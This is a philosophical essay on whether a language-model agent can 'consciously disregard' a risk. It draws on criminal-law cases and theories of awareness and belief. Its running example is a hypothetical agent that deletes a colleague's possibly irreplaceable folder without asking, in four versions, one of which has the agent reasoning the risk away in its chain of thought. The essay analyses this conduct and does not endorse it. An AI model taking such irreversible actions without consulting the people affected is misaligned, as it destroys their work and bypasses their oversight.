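# Whether a language model can consciously disregard a known risk

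## What recklessness requires and how it differs from negligence

In criminal law and much of moral philosophy, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and acts anyway, while a negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have been aware of. Both can do the same thing with the same result, so the difference lies in their state of mind. For example, a driver who pulls out of a side road knowing that a motorcycle may be coming is reckless, while a driver who does so without thinking about motorcycles is negligent.

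The distinction between recklessness and negligence is hard to apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models now run commands, delete files and send messages, often with nobody checking each step, and some of what they do is dangerous. Calling such an action reckless implies that the model was aware of the danger, and it is not obvious that a language model can be aware of anything. If it can't, then nothing it does is reckless, however much damage it causes. Its harmful actions would be more like a car's brakes failing, and even "negligent" might be the wrong word, since it makes little sense to say that something should have been aware of a danger if it could not have been.

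So a great deal hangs on awareness, and on how much of it recklessness demands.

### The elements of recklessness

The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal codes. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted it in 1962 and later republished it with explanatory notes. Thirty-four states enacted new criminal codes between 1962 and 1983, and the template influenced some part of each. Section 2.02 sets out four kinds of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, which is the least serious.

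Under paragraph (2)(c), a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless. Under paragraph (2)(d), a person who "should be aware of" such a risk is negligent. Awareness of the risk is almost the only difference, since both paragraphs require the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, and both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

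State legislatures word the idea slightly differently. Oregon's version, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025), covers a person who "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk. This separates awareness from disregard, which the Model Penal Code combines. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* has the shortest version, "the conscious disregard of a known risk". The Model Penal Code does not define "consciously", which has several senses.

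These definitions contain four elements: there is a risk, the risk is too big to be justified by the reasons for taking it, the person is aware of the risk, and the person goes ahead.

The first element requires only awareness of a risk. Someone who is aware that harm is "practically certain" meets the higher standard of knowledge, so the typical reckless person thinks the harm may well not happen and may sincerely hope it doesn't.

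Recklessness requires that the risk be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knowingly runs a substantial risk of killing the patient, but is not reckless, because the operation serves a proper purpose. *Crime and Culpability (2009)*, a book on the theory of criminal law, argues that the size of a risk and its justification are not really separate tests. That seems right, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a stranger is enormous if the reason for running it is a bet but small if the reason is a heart transplant. The person running the risk does not decide whether it is justified. Someone who sincerely believes that a good night out is worth the danger of driving home drunk is still reckless.

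The third element, awareness of the risk, requires more than awareness of the facts that create it. A man can know that he is holding a can of petrol and that he is smoking, yet not realise that he could start a fire. The American Law Institute called for both recklessness and negligence to be judged in light of "the circumstances known to" the actor, so even a negligent person may know a good deal. The negligent person fails to infer the danger from those circumstances. This distinction matters for language models because the text they are given often contains every relevant fact.

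In the definition of recklessness, disregarding a risk means acting despite being aware of it, whereas in everyday English people can also disregard something by never looking at it. The definition covers both people who weigh the risk at length and decide badly and people who think about it for half a second.

The Model Penal Code also usually requires awareness of the risk for criminal liability. When the definition of an offence names no mental state, section 2.02(3) requires at least recklessness, so proof of negligence alone is not enough to convict.

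### How English judges removed awareness and put it back

None of this was inevitable. English judges have tried it both ways within living memory.

The modern English test for recklessness goes back to the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham tore a gas meter off a cellar wall and took the eight shillings in it, but did not turn off the gas, although there was a stop tap within two feet. Gas seeped into the house next door and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade. He was charged with "maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing, and the trial judge told the jury that malicious meant wicked. The appeal judges held that malice in a statute requires either an intention to do the particular kind of harm that was done or recklessness about it, and that a reckless person "has foreseen that the particular kind of harm might be done" and carries on regardless. They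 quashed the conviction because the question of whether Cunningham had foreseen the danger had not been properly put to the jury, not because they found that he had been unaware of it.

In *Caldwell* (decided in 1981, reported in 1982), a majority of the House of Lords held that a defendant can be reckless without recognising a risk. The defendant, who was drunk and had a grudge, had set fire to his former employer's hotel while ten guests were asleep inside. Lord Diplock laid down a new test for criminal damage, which Crosby (2008) quotes in full in *Recklessness*. The defendant's act must create an obvious risk of damage, and the defendant must either have recognised some risk and gone on, or have "not given any thought to the possibility of there being any such risk". The second alternative is negligence, or something very like it, so Diplock's definition of recklessness is broader than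 the Model Penal Code's.

Diplock's first reason was that he thought a man too enraged or too drunk to notice a danger was no less blameworthy than one who notices it and trusts to luck. His second was that the *Cunningham* test forced juries to analyze the defendant's thoughts meticulously to tell whether he had failed to attend to a risk or had knowingly run it. A similar difficulty arises with language models, because it is hard to work out what went on inside them.

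For more than twenty years afterwards, "reckless" had two meanings in English law. Courts used Diplock's for criminal damage and the *Cunningham* meaning for violent offences under an 1861 statute. Diplock's meaning could produce harsh results. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a court reluctantly held that a fourteen-year-old girl of low intelligence, who was tired and hungry, had been reckless in burning down a garden shed, although the danger would not have been obvious to her even if she had stopped to think.

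Another fire led to the end of the *Caldwell* test. Two boys, aged eleven and twelve, lit newspapers in the yard behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it, causing about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had seen any risk that the fire would spread. The judge, bound by *Caldwell*, told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable man and to make no allowance for the boys' age. The jury convicted them.

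The House of Lords allowed the boys' appeal in *R v G* (2003). According to the case summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords reasoned that a person who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime. They restored awareness as a requirement, so for criminal damage a person is now reckless about a result only if he was aware of a risk that it would occur and if, in the circumstances known to him, it was unreasonable to take that risk. The boys' knowledge of the paper, the flames and the bin was not enough without awareness of the risk.

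Crosby objects that the Lords' test of pure awareness lets off callous people who never think about anybody else, and would have courts ask why the defendant gave the risk no thought. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposes a separate category of reckless manslaughter for killers who were aware of a risk of death or serious injury and unreasonably took it. Gross negligence manslaughter would remain for people who breached a duty of care and showed "culpable inadvertence" to the risk of death. The Commission regards these as different kinds of wrong but broadly equal in blame, so a defendant who was unaware of the risk would not necessarily be treated more leniently.

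Civil-law systems such as Germany's classify these mental states differently. They have a category called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harm as possible and reconciles himself to it, and they treat this as a form of intention.

### Language models and agents

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that an AI system has no legal personality. Nobody can therefore prosecute it, and an English court would currently ask only what a person or company knew. The discussion paper gives the example of a company whose AI system sends investors false statements that no human has checked. The company is reckless only if it was aware that the system might send falsehoods and unreasonably took that risk. People dispute whether awareness would be a sensible standard for the system itself, but we can still ask whether a language model could meet the definition of recklessness.

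A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers set the function's billions of internal numbers by training it, rather than writing its rules by hand. They train it first to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and then on further examples and exercises that favour useful answers.

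Each run of the function goes through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers these layers compute along the way are the model's activations. They change with every new piece of text, and researchers with access to the model can record them. A pattern in the activations can carry information that never appears in the output. For example, a model translating a letter might compute something that tracks whether the writer is angry, without producing the word "angry".

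Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. The model produces it like any other text, one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. A model can compute something without writing it down, and it can write something that has little to do with what it does next. The chain of thought is not a direct record of the model's activations, though it is tempting to use as evidence because people can read it.

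A language-model agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the result to the text, which the model then processes to write the next command. This repeats for as many steps as the job takes. Through a web browser, an agent can book a flight or press "delete". The Law Commission gives the example of an agent that could plan a holiday by choosing a destination, searching for somewhere to stay and booking the flights, with little or no human input.

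### One deleted folder, four versions

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space and someone asks an agent to free up space. The agent lists the files and finds a large folder that belongs to a colleague of the person who gave the instruction. Based on the folder's name, owner and dates in the listing, there is a 10% chance that it is the only copy of the colleague's records. Otherwise it is a duplicate that nobody will miss. Recreating the records would take 200 hours, while asking the colleague would take five minutes. The agent deletes the folder without asking.

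Deleting without asking is a bad risk to take here. A 10% chance of losing 200 hours of work is an expected loss of 20 hours, which is 240 times the five minutes it takes to ask. If asking settles the matter, it is worth doing whenever the chance that this is the only copy is above about 1 in 2,400. The same 10% risk might be acceptable if there were other reasons to delete first. For example, deleting first might be right if the disk were about to fill up and take down a hospital's systems within the minute.

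Nine times out of ten, deleting the folder causes no harm. A person who deleted it while aware of the risk would be just as reckless in those cases, although the lack of harm would limit what a prosecutor could charge.

In everything that follows, the risk, its size, its lack of justification and the deletion stay the same, and only what happened inside the agent before the deletion varies.

- Version A: nothing in the agent registers the risk. The listing goes in and the delete command comes out, and neither the chain of thought nor the activations carry any trace of the possibility that this is the only copy.
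- Version B: the agent writes the risk down and deletes the folder. Its chain of thought includes a sentence to the effect that these may be the colleague's only records, and the delete command follows.
- Version C: the activations register the risk but the text does not. Researchers who recorded the activations would find a pattern that carries the information "possibly the only copy", while the chain of thought deals only with disk space.
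- Version D: the agent talks itself into believing that the folder is a backup. The chain of thought raises the possibility of a sole copy, then observes that the folder is big and old, that big old folders are usually backups, and that this one must therefore be a backup too. By the time of the deletion the text treats the matter as closed.

"Registers" here means only that something in the system carries the information. Whether that amounts to awareness is in doubt. "Believing" in version D is meant in the same limited sense.

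If a person were at the keyboard, version A would match the case of the two boys behind the shop, where *Caldwell* and *R v G* can lead to opposite results. Version B looks like a textbook case of recklessness, at least for a person, because we normally treat people's private notes as a sign of what they were thinking. Version C has no close human counterpart, because no court has ever had a recording of a defendant's brain to compare with the defendant's words.

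Version D troubled lawyers long before language models existed. Critics of *Caldwell* noticed that a defendant who had considered the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none fell outside both halves of Diplock's test, because he had thought about the risk but had not recognised any. Crosby reports that no defendant successfully relied on this gap. The defendant in *Shimmen* tried, but lost on appeal because the court decided that he believed only that he had made the risk as small as he could, which meant that he was still aware of some risk. An earlier judgment, *Stephenson* (1979), held that an appreciation of the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, but that it counts even if he had "suppressed it or driven it out".

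The American Law Institute text also supports arguments on both sides. A mistake is a defence if it rules out the recklessness that the offence requires, so an honest belief that the folder was a backup could excuse a person. But the text defines a reasonable belief as one that the actor is not "reckless or negligent in holding", which implies that people can be reckless in how they come to believe something. Whether a person in version D was reckless would therefore depend in large part on whether his doubt had really gone by the time of the deletion, and on how he got rid of it.

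## What "conscious" means in conscious disregard

To disregard a risk consciously, a person has to be aware of it, and "aware" can mean at least five things. In the weakest sense, even a sleeping person can be aware of a risk. If the law required awareness in the most demanding sense, courts might have to acquit most of the drivers they now find reckless. Human cases are the best way to distinguish these senses, because our views about people are firmer than our views about machines.

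A woman drives past a primary school every morning at 45 miles an hour, where the limit is 30. The belief that matters for conscious disregard is that she might hit a child.

| Sense | What it means for the driver | Which other senses it entails |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional belief | She would agree that she might hit a child if somebody asked her. | None |
| Occurrent belief | The belief is before her mind as she passes the school, and she uses it, if only by weighing it and deciding to carry on. | Dispositional belief and access consciousness |
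| Access consciousness | As she drives, the information that she might hit a child is available to her for reporting, reasoning and controlling the car. | Dispositional belief, provided she takes the information to be true |
| Higher-order awareness | She is aware of her own state. She thinks something like "I know this is dangerous". | Dispositional belief and access consciousness, and occurrent belief if she also uses the belief |
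| Phenomenal consciousness | There is something it is like for her to be in that state, such as a flash of dread or the sound of the words in her head. | None |

A dispositional belief is easy to confuse with access consciousness because in either case the driver could tell a passenger about the danger. With a merely dispositional belief, though, something in her mind would have to change first. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, imagines a man, George, who sits next to Rachel instead of Jane. George is thinking about the view from Rachel's window, but he chooses the seat mostly because he unconsciously believes that Jane dislikes him. If somebody asked him about Jane, he might realise what he believed and start to reason about it. Until then, the belief influences what he does, but he can't reason with it.

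Access requires only that the information be available to the driver, who need not be thinking about children. In the same way, you can know which street you are on without saying its name to yourself.

Phenomenal consciousness is the only one of the five states defined in terms of experience. A newborn baby in pain has experiences but no beliefs about risk. Some philosophers doubt, however, that all four of the other states could exist without experience.

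### A telephone and a haystack

*R v Parker (Daryl)*, a 1976 Court of Appeal decision reported in 1977, concerned a man who fell asleep on the last train home one night in January 1975 and missed his stop. Parker had to pay for the extra distance, station staff would not let him use their private telephone, and he could not reach a taxi firm from the phone box outside. Two police officers said they saw him twice raise the handset to head height and smash it down, and part of the telephone broke. Parker testified that it "did not occur" to him that he might damage anything and that he was simply reacting to his frustration.

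The trial judge described the act as that of a man who "did not care whether or not damage resulted", and the jury convicted him. The appeal judges upheld the conviction. The test they adopted, according to teaching notes from the University of Western Ontario, covers a man who acts either knowing of a risk of damage or "closing his mind to the obvious fact" that there is one.

Parker surely had the dispositional belief, since he would have said yes if someone had stopped him and asked whether telephones break. But he denied that the danger had crossed his mind, and the phrase about closing his mind leaves unclear whether it had. If he noticed the danger for an instant and pushed the thought away, he was aware of it and was reckless in the ordinary sense. If his temper kept him from ever noticing it, he had nothing to close his mind to and was negligent.

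E-Law Resources' *R v Stephenson* summarises a case in which the phrase caused trouble. Stephenson, a homeless man with schizophrenia, made a hollow in a haystack to sleep in and lit a fire inside it because he was cold. The whole stack burned. A psychiatrist testified that someone with his illness could do this without ever thinking of the danger. The trial judge told the jury that schizophrenia might be one of the reasons why a man closes his mind to an obvious risk, and they convicted him. In 1979 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, because a man who did not foresee any risk of damage should not be liable.

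Stephenson presumably knew that straw burns. If having a relevant belief stored in memory were enough, he would have been guilty, so his acquittal is good evidence that the law requires more.

English courts still describe defendants as closing their minds to a risk. In *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006), as reported by E-Law Resources, a tipsy pedestrian ran into the road without looking and landed on a car's bonnet, causing £517 of damage. The magistrates found that he would have appreciated the risk and that he "deliberately closed his mind" to it, and his appeal against conviction failed. The House of Lords had already restored awareness as a requirement, so the phrase now has to describe someone who had at least some awareness of the risk.

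### Having the facts and drawing the inference

Someone could object that Stephenson believed only that straw burns in general, not that his own fire might burn that particular stack. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction between knowing the facts and seeing the danger in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994).

Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, was held in the men's prison system for credit card fraud. Officials moved her to a penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana, and placed her in the general population. She alleged that another prisoner beat and raped her within two weeks. She sued the officials for "deliberate indifference" to her safety, which violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and the courts had to decide what "deliberate indifference" meant.

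The justices adopted the criminal law's definition of recklessness. To be liable, an official must "be aware of facts from which the inference could be drawn" that there is a substantial risk of serious harm, "and he must also draw the inference". An official who knew the facts but believed, even unsoundly, that the risk was trivial is not liable. The justices sent the case back to be reconsidered because the trial court may have given too much weight to Farmer's failure to complain beforehand.

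In the deleted-folder example, the file listing gives the agent the facts. If the agent never infers from them that it may be deleting the only copy, it does not meet the *Farmer* test.

The judgment uses "aware", "knows" and "consciousness" more or less interchangeably, so it does not settle which of the five senses is right. But the justices accepted that officials' actual knowledge of a danger could be proved by showing, among other things, that they had expressly noted it in the past. This suggests that an official need not be thinking about the danger when signing the transfer.

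The U.S. Supreme Court also dealt with closed minds more carefully than the English judges had. A footnote describes an official who knows that some diseases are communicable and that staff are using a single needle for everyone's flu shot, but refuses to listen to a subordinate who he strongly suspects will explain the danger. The official does not escape liability, because his strong suspicion is a form of awareness.

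Proving conscious disregard doesn't require defendants' own accounts of their thoughts. A jury may, but need not, conclude that an official knew of a risk because the risk was obvious. Williams (1988), in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, makes the same point about English juries, which can generally find that a defendant knew what everyone would have known.

The test has still proved hard to apply. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reaffirmed that *Farmer* requires recklessness as criminal law defines it, after its panels had struggled with the question for most of three decades.

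### How much thought recklessness takes

On the view of awareness in Greenberg's *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* (2023), the driver who passes the school thinking about dinner can still be reckless. Greenberg gives the example of a driver who changes down a gear as she approaches a roundabout. She does it because she needs to, but she does not normally say to herself "I need to change down". Greenberg treats her awareness as a standing state, like knowledge, which can guide what she does without appearing in her stream of consciousness.

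Ferzan (2001), in *Opaque Recklessness*, sets a higher bar. She considers people culpable when they knowingly do something dangerous without thinking through why it is dangerous, since they know enough to decide against it. As Greenberg explains the view, they must consciously choose to take a risk, but their full understanding of how risky the act is need not be conscious. So a driver who thinks "this is a bit dodgy" and keeps her foot down is reckless even if she never pictures hitting a child, whereas a driver who thinks only about dinner is not. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, reports that Ferzan and Larry Alexander later held in *Crime and Culpability* that criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of risk.

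Requiring a thought at the time gives an odd result for habits. On her first morning, the driver may well notice the danger and decide to take the risk. By the hundredth morning she no longer notices it, so on Ferzan's test she has gone from reckless to negligent just by speeding repeatedly. Ferzan could answer that the first decision carries over to later drives, but then the hundredth drive is reckless because of a standing state rather than a thought at the time.

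Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, requires less for awareness. Greenberg cites his article on the special case of forgetting as identifying awareness with knowledge. Hatcher discusses an example by the philosopher George Sher that raises a problem for this view. Alessandra collects her children from school on a hot day, gets caught up in an argument about their misbehaviour for several hours, and forgets that the family dog is in the car. If someone had asked her where the dog was, she would have known at once. If awareness requires only knowledge, she was aware of the danger all afternoon and was therefore reckless. That seems wrong, because her terrible oversight was negligence. Someone who shares Husak's view could reply that Alessandra's knowledge lapsed while she had forgotten the dog, but that amounts to saying that the knowledge has to be available.

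Access consciousness handles both cases better. During the row, the danger to the dog was not available for Alessandra to reason with. It was available when she shut the car door, and Hatcher argues that she is to blame for failing, at roughly that moment, to make sure she would remember.

Suppose the driver goes even faster in the school holidays. Information about the children then affects how she drives, even if she isn't thinking about them. If she can also reply "I know, I know" when a passenger mentions the school, there is a strong case that she is aware of the danger in the sense that matters. Information can be more or less available, so some cases will be borderline, but courts already make judgments of degree when they decide how substantial a risk is.

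### Whether indifference can replace awareness

The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks awareness is the wrong way to distinguish recklessness from negligence. On the account that Greenberg examines, reckless people accept a risk as worth taking for the sake of what they are doing, while merely negligent people have not noticed the risk and are "pained" when they realise it was there. Duff holds that a person can sometimes show this acceptance by failing to notice the risk. For example, a man might attack someone so violently that there is an obvious risk of death, but never think about death because the victim's life matters so little to him. In earlier work Duff described the reckless person's attitude as practical indifference.

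This account distinguishes Parker from Stephenson rather well. Parker's failure to think about the telephone looks like a failure to care about it, as the trial judge said. Stephenson's failure to think about the haystack was probably a symptom of his illness. If both men told the truth, the awareness test does not easily distinguish them.

Greenberg replies that Duff's idea of accepting a risk unawares makes no sense. To accept a risk is to respond to a reason, namely that the risk exists, and nobody can respond to a reason they are unaware of. If I am hammering and don't know that I might go through your wall, I can stop because the doorbell rings, but I can't stop because of the danger. For the same reason, I can't accept the danger and carry on. Duff's violent attacker shows that he cares too little about people's lives in general, which is different from accepting a particular risk of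 ending one.

That seems right about acceptance, but it doesn't refute Duff's older idea of indifference, since Greenberg allows that people may be indifferent to things they haven't noticed. Greenberg objects that indifference can't be told apart from ordinary inattention when a life is at stake and the person was able to pay attention, but this is less convincing. An exhausted nurse who misreads a label and a guard who can't be bothered to look have both failed to pay attention, yet most of us think worse of the guard. We can do so without calling him reckless, because negligence can be more or less serious. Duff's indifference works better as a reason for punishing some negligence severely than as a replacement for awareness.

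Greenberg also explains why awareness should matter to culpability. In one case, a man smashes a window while showing off a martial arts move beside it. In another, a woman fells a tree onto a window she should have noticed. Both have a reason to stop, but only the man is aware of it, so he has an opportunity to act on it that she lacks. He goes ahead anyway, which makes him more culpable, other things being equal.

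### Levy's thesis and an objection to it

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. For a reckless act, the obvious one is the risk. Levy thinks luck prevents anyone from ever being morally responsible for anything, so the book is about what responsibility would require. Caruso (2015) sets out the argument in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*.

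Levy defines consciousness as "personal availability". Information is personally available to people when a wide range of ordinary cues would let them easily retrieve it for use in reasoning, and when it is also "online", meaning that it is shaping what they do or think. This is very close to access consciousness. Levy believes that such information is broadcast across many systems in the brain, so that people can check it against everything else they believe and value. Information that isn't broadcast can still produce complicated behaviour, but only in practised routines. Levy's example is changing gear, which Greenberg also uses as an example of acting on awareness.

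The book describes the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian. One night in 1987, apparently while sleepwalking, he drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. The court acquitted him. He could follow the road, but his victim's pleas to stop never reached the rest of his mind.

People need not be conscious of everything that influences them. In one experiment, trainee priests passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. Levy argues that the hurried trainees were still responsible, because they knew what they were doing even if they did not know how much the hurry was affecting them.

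Contributors to a discussion at the National Humanities Center (2010), responding to an earlier statement of Levy's view, pointed out that skilled action often goes better without conscious involvement and asked why anyone would want the kind of control that requires it. This is a fair point about skill, but it isn't much of a problem for a theory of recklessness, because a racing driver may steer best without thinking about steering and still know that racing is dangerous.

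Hatcher raises a more relevant objection. Zac steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. That belief makes the theft harder for him, but an unconscious wish to impress his dead father leads him to do it anyway. Zac is clearly to blame. Yet the widow's poverty does not guide his action, so it is not "online", and Levy's account seems to excuse him. This would be a serious problem for a theory of recklessness, because reckless people, like Zac, have a good reason to stop and act anyway.

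Levy could reply that a thought which gives Zac pause has shaped his thinking, and so counts as online. That would preserve the verdict on Zac, but not on a thief who has the same belief and isn't troubled by it. Hatcher's own version avoids this problem by requiring a person to be conscious of a reason and to act either because of it or in spite of it. Being conscious of a reason means that it is available to motivate the person's reasoning. Recklessness fits the "in spite of" condition.

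Zac's case is also a good argument against requiring higher-order awareness. He believes that the bag is a poor woman's, and he can be blameworthy even if he has never noticed that he believes it. If Matt King and Peter Carruthers are right that people are never conscious of their own beliefs and other attitudes, a higher-order requirement might acquit everybody. Levy, in *A role for consciousness after all*, replies that their evidence need not worry philosophers. If awareness of the risk is enough for recklessness, the outcome of that dispute does not matter here.

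### A reckless driver who feels nothing

The remaining sense is phenomenal consciousness, which none of the legal tests from *Cunningham* to *R v G* mentions. Parker had strong feelings that night and described them in court, but he needed to show that the danger had not occurred to him.

The philosophers mostly agree. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) argues that people are excused when they are unaware of the circumstances or consequences of what they do, and that the felt quality of their experience is irrelevant to whether they are excused. Levy says explicitly that he does not mean phenomenal consciousness.

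To test this, suppose the driver has a twin who behaves exactly as she does but has no experiences, which philosophers call a zombie. The twin speeds past the school, goes faster in the holidays and says "I know, I know" to the passenger. If the twin hit a child, a prosecutor could prove everything about the twin that would be needed to convict the driver. Caruso reports Levy's view that zombies "lack nothing in the way of awareness".

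The argument that access is enough goes like this:

1. To disregard a risk consciously is to be aware of it and go ahead in spite of it.
2. The awareness that recklessness requires is whatever gives an agent the opportunity to hold back because of the risk.
3. An agent has that opportunity if the information that there is a risk is available to it for report, reasoning and the control of action.
4. Information can be available in this way without any experience.
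5. So an agent can consciously disregard a risk without experiencing anything.

The first premise is just the definition. The second comes from Greenberg's explanation of why awareness matters. Findlay Stark and A. P. Simester, two theorists of criminal law, offer a rival explanation, that people who choose to run a risk align themselves with the harm. Greenberg gives what seems a good answer, the example of a foreman who reluctantly keeps up unsafe practices to meet a deadline. The foreman doesn't want anyone to get hurt, so it is hard to see how he is aligned with the danger, except that he knew about it and could have stopped because of it.

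The third premise requires all three kinds of availability. Hatcher points out that we could describe an automatic door as opening because it detects a pedestrian. But the door can't reason about pedestrians or report them, and nobody would call it reckless if it closed on someone.

Premise four is the most open to attack. Hatcher notes that a few philosophers, including Mendelovici and Woodward, argue that only phenomenal consciousness can represent anything occurrently, meaning actively at the time. If they are right, the twin has no occurrent awareness of the school or the children, and the argument fails. Most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists assume they are wrong, since the brain seems to represent much that we never experience.

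The law's silence about experience is weaker evidence than it looks, because every defendant so far has presumably had experiences and judges have never had to say whether they matter. Surveys don't help much either. Hatcher cites one by Joshua Shepherd in which people were less inclined to blame a man for punching someone standing in the blind half of his visual field. But the man lacked both the experience of seeing the person and ordinary access to the fact that someone was there, and either absence could explain the result.

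The twin is also a generous comparison for a language model, because it is stipulated to have all the access that a human driver has. The argument shows that a lack of feeling would not by itself stop a model from being reckless, but a lack of access still could. In version C of the folder example, we would have to establish that the agent could report the information in its activations and reason with it.

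### Whether blame needs more

Some people will object that the argument leaves out something important, and that nobody could sensibly be angry with the twin. The best case for this objection starts from Hatcher's definition of blameworthy people, which follows a long tradition, as appropriate targets of resentment, indignation and guilt. Guilt is a painful feeling, and if it makes sense to blame only those who could feel it, then it makes no sense to blame the twin, which cannot feel sorry even when it says it is.

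A related argument is that we resent reckless drivers partly because they cared too little about the people they endangered. If caring about someone involves feeling something for them, the twin could never have cared, and we would have no more reason to resent its indifference than to resent bad weather. Duff's account comes closest to making feeling part of recklessness, since he expects a merely negligent person to be pained on discovering the risk. Taken literally, this would mean that even the honest oversights of a being that can't feel pain might look reckless, because it would never react as a negligent person does. It makes more sense to treat the pain as evidence of what a person cares about, and a change in behaviour could be evidence of that too.

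These arguments have some force, but they are about blame, and someone can be reckless without being blameworthy. Suppose a four-year-old has learned that the baby might fall if she tips the pram, and she tips it anyway to see what happens. She disregards a risk she is aware of. We don't blame her as we would an adult, but we can excuse her without pretending she was unaware of the risk. Hatcher likewise treats being conscious of a reason as only one condition of blame, and adds that only persons can be blameworthy.

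Someone could still object that "reckless" implies blame, and the Model Penal Code does list recklessness among its kinds of culpability. If that objection is right, we should call the twin something else, perhaps "knowingly dangerous". It would still have known about the children and driven past them at 45 miles an hour, and anyone deciding whether to let it drive again would want to know that.

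## Ascribing a belief about risk from behaviour

The driver's zombie twin is imaginary, so we could stipulate what it believed. When a real agent deletes a folder, someone has to find out what it believed, if it believed anything. Juries infer what defendants knew largely from how the defendants behaved, and philosophers have a theory of why this works that may extend to machines.

### Dennett's intentional stance

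In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A chess computer is one example. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a strong player often can by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to explain or predict what it does.

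This leaves open whether the chess computer has beliefs or whether it is just convenient to pretend that it does. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described two opposing views of belief. Realists liken having a belief to having a virus, which is an objective matter of what is inside a person. Their opponents liken it to having style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of whoever is judging. Dennett wanted a position in between. He accepted that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" (quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*), but held that we can discern it only by taking the intentional stance.

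To show how something could be both, Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. An Earthling overhears one end of a phone call, in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and asks him to pick up wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian needs an immense calculation to predict the same thing, and finds the Earthling's success miraculous. Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. The husband still arrives with the wine if he takes a different road or stops at a different shop.

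Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is real enough because it helps you predict when the chair will tip over, even though you would never find it by sawing the chair open. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Shapes called gliders move across the grid, and someone who follows them can predict what will happen without working out every cell. The predictions sometimes fail, for example when a glider hits something, but they are so much quicker that the occasional mistake is acceptable.

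Interpretationism turns this into a theory of what beliefs are. It holds that a system has a belief if and only if ascribing that belief explains its behaviour well. (Dennett used the word differently in 1981, for the view that whether someone has a belief depends on the interests of the person ascribing it.) You can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer while denying that it has beliefs, but an interpretationist must accept that it has them if the stance works well enough.

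In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a good explanation of behaviour should be simpler than its rivals and make accurate predictions about a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. By this standard, apples don't have beliefs or desires, since saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity and predicts less. People do have them, since a desire for coffee and a belief about how to get it explain why somebody bought one far more simply than a description of their cells would.

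### The argument about the folder

For the agent that deleted its user's colleague's folder, an interpretationist could argue as follows:

1. An agent believes something if ascribing that belief to it, along with suitable desires and other beliefs, best explains how it behaves and would behave across a wide range of circumstances.
2. The belief that the folder might be the only copy is part of the best explanation of how this agent behaves and would behave.
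3. So this agent believed the folder might be the only copy.

The first premise is the half of interpretationism that the argument needs. The second is a factual claim, and the deletion doesn't support it, since the agent deletes the folder in all four versions of the example. If anything, it is evidence against the claim. An agent that wanted to protect the colleague's records, and believed it might be about to destroy them, would have asked first. So either the agent lacked the belief or it did not care enough about the records, and we can't tell which from a single act.

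This problem affects reckless acts in general, because a reckless agent believes there is a risk and acts anyway. We need situations in which acting on the belief takes almost no effort or sacrifice, so that even an agent with little concern for the colleague would do it. Unlike a court trying a human defendant, researchers can create these situations by saving the agent's text from just before the deletion and restarting the model from that point as often as they like, changing one thing each time.

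| Situation | What the belief predicts | If the agent does it | If the agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent is about to take over the job | It warns the other agent about the folder | Strong support, if nothing prompted the warning | Some evidence against, though handover notes leave things out |
| It can make a backup in one minute | It copies the folder before deleting it | Strong support only if it doesn't also copy obvious duplicates | Strong evidence that it lacks the belief or doesn't care at all |
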